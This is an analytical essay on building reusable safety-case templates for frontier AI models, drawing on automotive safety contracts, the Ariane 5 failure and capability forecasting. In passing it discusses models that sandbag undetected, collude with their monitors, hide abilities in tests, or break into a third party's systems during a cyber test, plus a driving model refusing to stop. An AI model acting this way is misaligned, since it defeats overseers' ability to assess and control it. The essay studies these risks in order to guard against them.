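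Some parts of a safeguards argument depend on what the model cannot do. Clymer and colleagues dismiss the possibility that their assistant behaves well only during tests, partly because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough. Since GPT-6 Astra can sandbag undetected when pushed to, a developer should not copy that reasoning into a template for a future model. If OpenAI discovers that a High model can undermine its safeguards, for example by colluding with the AI systems that monitor it, the company's framework suggests requiring a safeguards argument that holds despite that ability.

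A change in the safeguards alone can make old results unreliable. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it released were smaller than those in the public challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to get past. The company promised to review its assumptions before releasing a model with significantly different abilities. A large enough jump in ability can require a higher standard, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* acknowledged when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level.

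## Recording the assumptions that let an argument be reused

A prepared argument holds only under certain conditions, whether it rests on the model's inability or on safeguards. Car makers have a procedure for handling such conditions, because their suppliers often have to argue that a part is safe before anyone has designed the vehicle it will go into.

### Parts built before the vehicle

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, covers harm from malfunctions and requires a safety case. A carmaker normally starts from an "item", which consists of at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator that together perform a vehicle function. Engineers list the item's hazards, rate them from ASIL A to ASIL D (the strictest), set safety goals, and work out what each piece of hardware and software must do to meet those goals.

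A supplier that wants to sell one part to several carmakers has no item to start from, so the standard lets it develop the part as a "safety element out of context." The supplier assumes the results of the missing steps, including the components around the part and the safety requirements a vehicle would place on it. It builds and tests the part against those assumptions and delivers them with the part. The integrator, the company that puts the part into a vehicle, must check that each assumption is true of that vehicle. If one is false, the integrator must work out what the mismatch affects.

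Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden point out in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the standard leaves companies to decide how to record and check all this. They write each assumption into a contract, together with a guarantee about how the part will behave if the assumption is true.

A strong contract's assumption must hold wherever anyone uses the part, while a weak contract's must hold only where the integrator needs the guarantee that depends on it.

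### One lifting arm in two machines

Šljivo and colleagues try this on software for wheel loaders, the construction vehicles that scoop up material and tip it into trucks. When the driver presses a button, the software moves the lifting arm to a stored position. The driver can take over again by moving a lever.

The supplier does not know which loader will use the software, so it assumes two hazards. The arm might move unexpectedly and endanger people nearby. A hydraulic leak might spray oil that catches fire on a hot surface. The software could make the leak worse by continuing to drive an arm that is barely rising. The supplier derives six requirements from these hazards and writes six contracts to meet them.

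| Type | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The integrator sets a speed limit of at most 20 km/h | The software switches off above that limit |
| Strong | The lever signal stays within 1 radian of its centre | The software switches off if the driver moves the lever or another input is out of range |
| Strong | The integrator sets a timer to between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's full raising time | The software switches off if a movement takes longer |
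| Weak | The angle sensor and the stored position never give a wrong value | The software never sends a wrong value to the hydraulics |
| Weak | The button signal never arrives unprompted, and the lever signal never goes missing | The software never commands a movement nobody asked for |
| Weak | The sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians and the hydraulics to 0.01, and the stored position adds no error | The arm stops within 0.04 radians of the stored position |

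The last guarantee depends on the software itself being accurate to 0.01 radians, so that the errors add up to at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04 radians, or about 2.3 degrees. At first, the supplier can only aim for that accuracy. After building the software, the supplier measures its actual accuracy and updates the contract.

The researchers then put the software into two machines. The first is a giant loader that works on closed construction sites and takes about ten seconds to raise its arm. The second is a small loader that often works outside construction sites and raises its arm in half the time.

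Both machines have to satisfy the strong contracts, but with different settings. The giant loader needs a speed limit of 20 km/h and a timer set between 10 and 12 seconds, while the small one needs a limit of 10 km/h and a timer set between 5 and 6 seconds. If an integrator copied the 12-second setting into the small loader, the software could feed a leak for more than twice as long as the arm ever needs to rise. The contract rules this out because it ties the timer to the arm's speed, whereas a fixed maximum of 12 seconds would have allowed it.

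The weak contracts matter less for the giant loader. Its work doesn't need precision, so its builder treats the stopping position as a question of quality and leaves it out of the safety argument. The small loader needs precision, so its builder fits a better sensor and adds a code that detects errors in the stored position. The builder doesn't promise that the sensor and the stored position will never be wrong, because that would cost too much, so the argument about the stopping position relies only on the accuracy contract.

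Each builder finds out which contracts hold in its machine and assembles a new safety argument from those contracts and their evidence, rather than reusing a finished one. The supplier has to record a test's conditions as assumptions of the contract that the test supports, so that anyone who reuses the result sees them. People still have to match the supplier's assumed requirements to the machine's real ones, which is difficult to automate.

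In a longer report on the method, Šljivo and colleagues suggest that when an assumption fails, the integrator can modify or replace the part, or redesign the system around it, for instance by adding a wrapper that converts the part's signals. They also consider assumptions that somebody forgot to write down. One component's timing guarantee might depend on the settings of a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), while the contract for a related component never mentions the compiler. The engineers then have to add the missing assumption or write a new contract.

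### From Kelly's patterns to templates for AI

Safety case patterns make reasoning reusable, as contracts do for the facts about a part. The idea goes back to Tim Kelly's work at the University of York in the 1990s. Lee and colleagues credit Kelly and others with early methods for reusing an argument's structure across projects. Later researchers wrote patterns for machine learning, covering topics such as data quality and monitoring during use.

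A pattern is often a diagram with parts left for the user to fill in. One pattern in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts with the claim that "{AI System (AIS)}" is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The curly brackets mark a term that the user must replace with the name of a real system. Other symbols mark branches that are optional, that the user must choose between, or that must be repeated, for instance once for each AI model in a larger system.

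Lee and colleagues, most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have built a library of reusable templates for AI safety arguments. Each template fixes a type of claim, a form of argument and the kinds of evidence that suit them. The user fills in the system, its limits and the test results. For example, a template for a comparative claim fixes the reasoning for claiming that a new system is no worse than an old one, and the user names the old system, chooses the measures and supplies the scores.

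The templates have to include more than many published cases do. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often called a system "no worse than" another without saying how thoroughly the other system had been checked. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release. The library's users must therefore state any comparison system or threshold they rely on, the quality their evidence must have, and the changes that should trigger a new check.

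It also contains four patterns for situations that recur with AI: testing that keeps revealing new abilities, comparison where nobody knows the right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on several thresholds. Lee and colleagues tried the comparison pattern on a pilot system that helps a government evaluate suppliers' bids for contracts.

Previously, two people scored each bid independently. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them, working from the bid and the scoring rules. The developers did not train it on past decisions, because that would have raised its agreement with human reviewers without showing that it reasoned well. No correct scores exist to test against, so the argument's top claim is only that a person working with the AI is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people.

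The evidence came from 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and human-AI pairs 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues call the human-AI result slightly better. But if each tender counts once, the gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender, so the evidence only supports saying that the two kinds of pairs were about equally consistent.

The paper also compares the result with a 5% tolerance, but applies that tolerance in two ways. In the formula, it limits the difference between the two kinds of pair, so an AI pair with 8% inconsistency would still pass, whereas in the results it limits the AI pair's own rate, so the same pair would fail. The pilot passes under both rules, but anyone who reused the template with a worse result would need to know which one applied.

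The pilot also rests on some assumptions that are easy to miss. The person and the AI scored the synthetic tenders independently, but in use the AI also gives the remaining reviewer its assessments and reasons. If the reviewer reads them first, agreement could rise because the reviewer defers to the AI. The trial also did not test later versions of GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues warn that a model's supplier may update it in ways the system's owner can't control, and they recommend continued monitoring of agreement and fairness. A contract for this system should explicitly require the reviewer to score each bid before seeing the AI's answer, and require a new trial for each new model version.

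### Ariane 5 and an argument that had been true before

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 because engineers had reused both a component and the reasoning behind it. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course and broke up. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion. The system was almost the same as the one on the older Ariane 4.

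Part of its software converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the system shut down. The backup, running the same software, had shut down for the same reason 72 milliseconds earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

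The engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow in this way and protected four of them. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and left them unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. Their reasoning held for Ariane 4's flight path. But the project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the system's requirements, so nobody reading the requirements could have seen the mismatch. The source code also didn't record why the engineers had left the three variables unprotected.

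The calculation wasn't useful at that point in the flight. It aligned the system before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while afterwards so that the ground crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, but Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need this.

An engineer could have written the missing entry as a short strong contract, requiring the value to stay below 32,768 for as long as the calculation runs, and checked it with a simulated flight. The board concluded that a ground test using Ariane 5's expected flight data would have exposed the fault. It recommended that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in the code and its justification documents.

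The CSIRO library allows similar reasoning, which Lee and colleagues call analogical. In their example, a new diagnostic tool counts as safe because it has the same model and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface has changed. They warn that such analogies weaken as systems diverge. The unit reused on Ariane 5 had hardly changed, but the rocket around it had. A list of the tool's unchanged components would therefore be weak evidence unless someone also compared the hospitals, the patients and the way doctors use the results.

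### When the part itself is unknown

The supplier of the lifting-arm software knows the software it is selling, and the only unknown is the vehicle. The software receives a handful of signals, each with a numerical range, and the supplier can rewrite the code until it meets its guarantees.

An AI developer that drafts a safety argument before training is in almost the opposite position. It knows its own servers, monitoring and response times, but it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. It can write down a guarantee such as "the model cannot raise a data analyst to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice", as in the cyber inability template, but this is a prediction. If testing disproves it, the developer has to retrain the model, restrict it or use a different argument, because it can't fix the problem by correcting a few lines of code.

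The updating step in the Mälardalen method is the closest match, since the supplier also writes some contracts with target figures and replaces those figures later. But the supplier already knows which figures it will need, such as the accuracy of the arm, because it knows that the part moves an arm. An AI developer may not know that a figure is missing until the model does something nobody thought to test. The range of inputs is also hard to specify, because the text people might send to a chatbot has no equivalent of "between 0 and 3 radians".

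Once other companies build products on the model, the settings in which it will be used are unknown too. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for safety in a particular setting, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. "Upstream" safety covers issues beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A company that puts someone else's model into a car has to deal with both.

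In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with Talk2Drive, software that turns a driver's spoken commands into instructions for the vehicle. Each model received 30 commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. Some answered in under a tenth of a second, while others took many seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres a second, so an answer that takes many seconds comes too late for steering or braking.

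One model refused an instruction to stop. Refusals are a central part of a safeguards argument against misuse, but in a car the same caution can be dangerous. The experiment was meant to show that such failures exist, and it gives no estimate of how often they would happen on the road. The company fitting the model can do little to correct the problem at its source, because it does not control the training and has minimal access to the technical details. It can choose another model, test it in the vehicle and add monitoring. A carmaker that buys a safety element out of context receives written assumptions and evidence from the supplier, whereas a company that buys access to a general-purpose model may have to discover many of the assumptions itself.

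### Why the context has to stay in

Safety engineers have drawn different conclusions from this. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, argue that general-purpose AI can fall outside established assurance methods, which depend on a specific context, and look for ways to extend those methods. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, arguing that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without the setting in which it runs. For many safety-critical uses, it recommends simpler models that engineers can analyse.

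That advice makes sense for steering a car, but it's less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a chatbot, because a stranger could misuse the model to plan an attack regardless of how paying customers use it.

Habli and colleagues take a position between these two with the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. They put a case about the AI model inside a case about the system that uses it, and put both inside an ethical case about who gains from the system and who bears its risks. For a general-purpose model, the model's part of the case covers dangerous abilities and the controls on them. They accept that some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests, is worrying in every setting. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model doesn't behave this way, and to assess the safety risk as soon as they know where people will use the model.

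Their example of a model for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why knowledge of the setting matters. The model recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. A sudden large change in dose can harm the patient, and the model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. The figure fell to 8% after the researchers changed the model's inputs and penalised these changes during training. They had to know the drug's effects before they could define the dangerous behaviour or test for it.

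Even an upstream argument contains some context. Habli and colleagues point out that a model cannot produce a biological attack without a person who has hostile intentions and the necessary resources. The inability and safeguards templates already describe such people by their skills, time and budget. If one of those descriptions becomes inaccurate, the argument may fail even if the model has not changed.

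### Assumptions for an AI template

A developer could borrow the distinction between strong and weak contracts for its own templates. If an assumption that every template needs is false, the developer can't use any of them until it has dealt with the problem, while an assumption behind only one kind of argument matters only if the developer relies on that argument. Each recorded assumption also needs someone to watch for the observation that would void it. Feakins and colleagues note in their critique of frontier safety cases that safety engineers already keep hazard logs, sometimes with a tracking system that assigns the work on each hazard. A developer could track its assumptions in the same way.

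The list below applies this to the inability and safeguards arguments. Curly brackets mark figures and terms that the developer and its reviewers should agree on before training. The third entry applies whether or not the model was sandbagging.

| Needed for | Assumption | Observation that voids it |
|---|---|---|
| Every template | Testers examined the version that users will get | The developer changes the weights or gives the model a tool that testers did not have |
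| Every template | Testers got as much out of the model as {attacker} could | Outsiders raise its score by more than {margin} |
| Every template | The model does not hold back in tests | Training on a few correct answers raises its score by more than {margin} |
| Every template | Customers use the model only for {stated uses} | A customer connects it to something else, such as a vehicle's controls |
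| Inability | A model that fails the easiest attacks will fail harder ones | The model solves hard tasks about as often as easy ones |
| Safeguards | The weights stay on the developer's servers | Someone steals or publishes them |
| Safeguards | At most {number} people a year attempt the harm | Threat reports show more attempts |
| Safeguards | Staff close any public jailbreak within {number} days | A jailbreak keeps working for longer |
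| Safeguards | The model cannot get around its monitors | It does so in a test, even if testers told it to try |

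## Forecasting before training which argument a model will need

A developer with both an inability template and a safeguards template still has to decide which to work on first. Safeguards can take up to a year to put in place, so the developer needs a forecast of the model's abilities to decide whether to start building safeguards before training.

Before training, the developer knows roughly how much computing power (compute) it will use. It can use the compute to predict the model's loss, the loss to predict a benchmark score, and the score to predict whether the model will have a dangerous ability. The prediction becomes less reliable at each step.

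### From compute to loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next piece of text, loss falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a standard formula for this:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The developer finds E, A, B, α and β by training small models and fitting the curve to their results. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can work out which combination of N and D gives the lowest loss.

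OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes a test of this kind of prediction. OpenAI fitted a simpler curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is final loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

The constants hold only for one way of training, so a developer that changes the model's design or the mix of training text has to fit them again. An error in E, the part of the loss that scale can't remove, matters more for large models because E makes up most of their loss.

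### From loss to a benchmark score

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a formula for the next step that works when a score improves predictably:

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

Here y is the score, x is the loss, and a, b and c come from earlier models. (The paper calls x the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, but elsewhere it describes exponentiating the loss itself.)

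The table shows both steps for an imaginary series of models. The loss starts at 2.9 and approaches a floor of 1.7. Every hundredfold increase in compute halves the distance to the floor. The benchmark is a four-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, and the score is 0.25 + 20 × exp(−2x), where x is the loss.

| Compute (operations) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.90 | 31% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.30 | 45% |
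| 10²⁶ | 2.00 | 62% |
| 10²⁸ (forecast) | 1.85 | 74% |

If the forecast loss is wrong by 0.03 in either direction, the score will be between 72% and 78%. An error of that size rarely changes which argument a developer should prepare. The error could be much larger if the score stops following the formula.

Lourie and colleagues went back to an earlier study's results on 46 benchmark tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably with scale. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat before suddenly rising. The sudden rises are the most dangerous for an inability argument, because every small model fails the task and there is no reason in the trend to expect the next model to pass.

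The 39% comes from one study's models, tested mostly on ordinary knowledge and reading tasks, so it is not the chance that a forecast of hacking ability will be right. But the tasks were well known, and the researchers didn't have to look for odd ones to find failures.

Even a task that scales predictably in one study may not do so in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On a test of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean trend in one study and rose and fell in the other. The studies shared some training text, but one offered fewer answer choices. Results can also depend on the text used to measure loss. On a test of conversational question answering, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, and worse when they measured it on computer code.

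In a 2024 paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained part of why the abilities of frontier models had remained so hard to predict. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The probability a model assigned to the right answer tracked compute fairly well, but the relationship weakened when the researchers used that probability to mark the model right or wrong, because the mark also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and no wrong answer more than 25%, so it is marked right. A larger model gives the right answer 40% but one wrong answer 45%, so it is marked wrong even though it is better at recognising the right answer.

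A developer can reduce this problem by forecasting a finer measure. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. The predictions were mostly close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI also reported a task on which performance had fallen as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

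A finer measure, such as partial credit, helps less when the harm is all or nothing. An exploit that is 90% correct may not work at all, so successful attacks can rise suddenly even when partial-credit scores rise smoothly.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews more hopeful research, which shows that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the pretraining data stays the same. This holds even when the model's size, design or way of splitting up text changes. The result helps a developer that is scaling up a model it already understands. But developers often change their data between generations, and some filter out dangerous material as a safeguard, which also changes the data.

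### Forecasting from other companies' models

A developer can also learn from existing models. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and two colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use the published scores of many models instead of training a new series of small models. They found that one weighted combination of each model's benchmark scores explains about 80% of the variation in those scores across models. They treated this combination as a measure of general ability and used it, with two more such combinations, to predict results on other tasks.

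Pimpale and colleagues point out that this method needs several benchmark scores from a new family of models before it can predict anything else about that family. A developer still planning the family doesn't have those scores. The developer could predict from compute alone using an older family, but the forecast would miss any improvement in algorithms and so would probably be too low.

To get around this, Pimpale and colleagues forecast from a model's release date. They first fit a straight line from the date to a measure of general ability, and then an S-shaped curve from general ability to the benchmark score:

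z = c × date + d

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × z + f)))

For z, they tried the combined benchmark score and Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. They tested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting the curves to older models and predicting the scores of the best newer ones. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square error) in percentage points.

| General ability measured by | Forecast from compute | Forecast from release date |
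|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step methods, probably because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. A developer knows more about its own algorithms than these outsiders did, so it may be able to forecast better from compute than they did.

The errors are likely to be larger in a real forecast. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, whereas a developer may need to forecast a year ahead. There were also few leading models to learn from.

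Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how AI agents (models that use tools and work through a task in steps) would score on three tests. In February 2025, they predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of a set of software problems, and agents with simple scaffolding would solve 54%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they predicted 66% for the best agents and 55% for those with simple scaffolding. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

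Elicitation matters more here than the choice of curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. This 29-point gap is about three times the 9.5-point error of the method they used. A forecast for a safety argument therefore has to specify how hard an attacker will work to bring out the model's abilities, as the inability template also requires.

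### Gains from later stages of training

The loss formula covers only pretraining. Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining and from letting the model reason longer before it answers. N and D measure neither, so two models with the same pretraining loss can have very different hacking scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that the difficulties of predicting scores build up over several training stages.

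Pimpale and colleagues left out both sources of improvement and warned that their forecasts might therefore be too low. Forecasts based on dates include such gains only if the gains continue at the old pace. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes a faster pace among newer models, whose time horizons (METR's measure of task length) doubled about every three and a half months instead of about every seven. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the old trend implies under seven hours a year later, and the new one more than 21. According to the post, the tasks are all coding tasks, which AI companies concentrate on, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

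The developer can make a second forecast between pretraining and reinforcement learning, when it has measured the loss and can try reinforcement learning on a small scale. This leaves less time to build safeguards. However, OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require safety documentation before a reinforcement learning run continues, and reviewers could examine the new forecast then.

### OpenAI's forecast for cybersecurity

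On 10 December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the rise to continue and said it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) links the rise partly to models working for longer on their own, which makes brute-force attacks easier.

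OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, about two months after the announcement. The forecast was useful even though two scores are too few to estimate an error and the models weren't the same kind, since Codex-Max specialises in coding. OpenAI needed only to decide that High was likely enough to start preparing a safeguards argument, which didn't require a precise date.

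The same two scores gave very little information about Critical, the next threshold. Extended in a straight line, they rise by about 16 points a month and reach 100% in around six weeks. An S-shaped curve is more realistic. Fitting one uses the scores' log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which rise from −0.99 to 1.15, or by about 0.72 a month. At that rate, the scores reach 95% in early February 2026 and 99% in April. After that, the exercises can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

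Neither curve marks the point at which a model becomes Critical, meaning able to attack hardened real-world targets with little or no human help. In a capture-the-flag exercise, someone has planted the flag and knows there is a way to reach it. A model could solve every exercise and still be far from Critical, or become Critical while still failing some of them.

OpenAI's description of High made the distance between the thresholds harder to judge. In the December post, OpenAI describes a High model as one that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first of these abilities is already close to Critical. The remaining difference is mostly in how many systems the model can break into and how little help it needs, and OpenAI's two scores measured neither. A useful forecast of Critical would have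 needed a harder test on which models still had room to improve, such as one that counted the hardened targets a model could break into alone.

OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical by 1 September 2026, about seven months after the first High model. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. If the safeguards for a tier take a year to build and models spend seven months in the tier below, the developer has to start building them before any model reaches the lower tier. The EU code calls for a date only for the next tier up, which would not have been enough here.

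The last step is to judge how much real danger a test score implies. No formula exists for this, and people can get it wrong even when they have the finished model. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a third party's systems during a cyber test. In *The Defender's Window*, the company's co-founder Greg Brockman concluded that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. Better forecasts of test scores would not have corrected that mistake.

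### Anthropic meets a threshold by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic went further than OpenAI and used a forecast to decide that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the company's own research. It announced this in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its preparations to sell shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

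According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as would normally take two. Anthropic compares the pace with both the progress it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help. Automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and it must seem likely that progress will speed up further if the trend continues.

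It makes sense to include expectations as well as observations, because observations come late. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is already over. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement has this problem because it requires several months of progress at five times the old pace.

Anthropic's observations were also too close to the threshold to show whether its models had crossed it. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible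 that the models had already crossed the threshold. Using the private report's figures, METR calculated a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

That review was part of a broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks working with internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies but receives free access to models from them.

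*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. It compared the past year with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress before AI helped much. If that progress was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a factor of 2 becomes about 1.7.

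Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also estimates how much AI must be raising researchers' productivity. Progress depends on both better algorithms and more compute, so doubling progress through algorithms alone requires finding algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find.

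Staff at Anthropic informally report a figure of about 12. This seems to support the calculation, but people judge their own productivity badly. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and answers to such questions are often poorly calibrated.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up progress had been too low. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A developer that had postponed its preparations because of such a forecast would have started too late.

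Anthropic's decision moved it towards stricter precautions. At this threshold, its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and assessing alignment systematically. A day before the filing, Anthropic had reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not seem to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about where research is heading. Together they gave Anthropic a reason to begin the stricter work before it had a model that clearly required it.

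Outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic could have given its reviewers a dated prediction in confidence. They could then have compared it with the next model's results and judged how much to trust the company's next forecast.

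### How wide an error a developer can accept

The error that matters depends on what a wrong choice would cost. Let p be the chance that the new model will need a safeguards argument, K the cost of preparing one that turns out to be unnecessary, and H the cost of needing one and not having it. The developer should prepare the safeguards argument first if p × H is greater than K, or in other words if:

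p > K/H

If early preparation costs $10 million and holding back a finished model for five months costs $100 million, the developer should start on safeguards early when the chance of needing them is above 10%. A forecast that puts the chance between 20% and 90% is wide, but it is precise enough for this decision.

Suppose also that the inability argument would no longer hold if the model reached 60% on some test. The table gives the chance of reaching that score for three forecasts, assuming that errors follow a bell curve. One column uses Pimpale and colleagues' typical error of 9.5 points, and the next doubles it to allow for a longer forecast.

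| Forecast score | Chance of reaching 60% (error of 9.5 points) | Chance of reaching 60% (error of 19 points) | Prepare first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 6% | Inability argument |
| 42% | 3% | 17% | Safeguards argument |
| 50% | 15% | 30% | Safeguards argument |

Doubling the error changes the decision for the forecast of 42%, but not for those of 30% and 50%. The 42% forecast is therefore too uncertain to base the decision on. In that case, the developer should begin with the safeguards, because they take longer to build and the developer can still write the inability argument while the model is training.

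The figure of 0.1% is far too confident because a bell curve doesn't account for a sudden jump in scores or a new method of reinforcement learning. The forecast of 30% justifies waiting only if scores on that test have risen predictably in the developer's own models, trained in a similar way. If the developer has no such record, or the test is new, it should treat the forecast as inconclusive and start work on the safeguards.

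The same reasoning applies to dates. A developer that treated 90% on Cybench as its threshold, and needed a year to build safeguards, would count back from April 2026, the early end of Pimpale and colleagues' interval. It would have had to start in April 2025, two months after the forecast came out. Counting back from the central estimate would have given it until December 2025. The late end, in 2029, does not affect when the work should begin.

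The developer still needs to test the trained model. A forecast is evidence about models trained in similar ways, which is not enough to show that this particular model lacks an ability. Forecasts are also likely to miss sudden jumps in ability, where a mistaken inability argument does the most damage. A safeguards argument needs tests too, because developers can't estimate from compute and loss how long a red team will take to find a jailbreak.

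Reviewers can therefore let a forecast move a model to a stricter branch, as Anthropic did, but should require test results before moving it to a less strict one. They should also keep the forecast to compare with the results. If the developer predicted 60% and the model scores 35%, the model may be weaker than expected, the testers may have failed to draw out its full ability, or the model may have held back. The developer should rule out the last two explanations before using the low score in an inability argument.

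## Choosing an argument when the evaluation results are in

Once testers have scored the trained model, the developer uses the selection rule to choose one of the prepared arguments. Scores always leave some doubt about what a model can do, so the rule has to set how much doubt is acceptable. If the rule selects the wrong argument, the developer might claim that a dangerous model is unable to cause harm and release it without the safeguards it needs, or might put heavy safeguards on a harmless one.

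The second mistake is usually less harmful, because a company can switch off safeguards it turns out not to need but cannot undo an attack. Still, when Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, it accepted that the classifiers would block some legitimate requests and moderately increase computing costs. The safeguards also took up a lot of staff time. Holden Karnofsky, who now works on the company's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he is unsure whether resisting jailbreaks in this area was worth all the effort.

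Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, given the results. Let B be the cost of burdening a harmless model, and M the extra cost of claiming inability for a dangerous model instead of safeguarding it. The developer should choose the safeguards argument if q × M is greater than (1 − q) × B, which is the same as:

q > B/(B + M)

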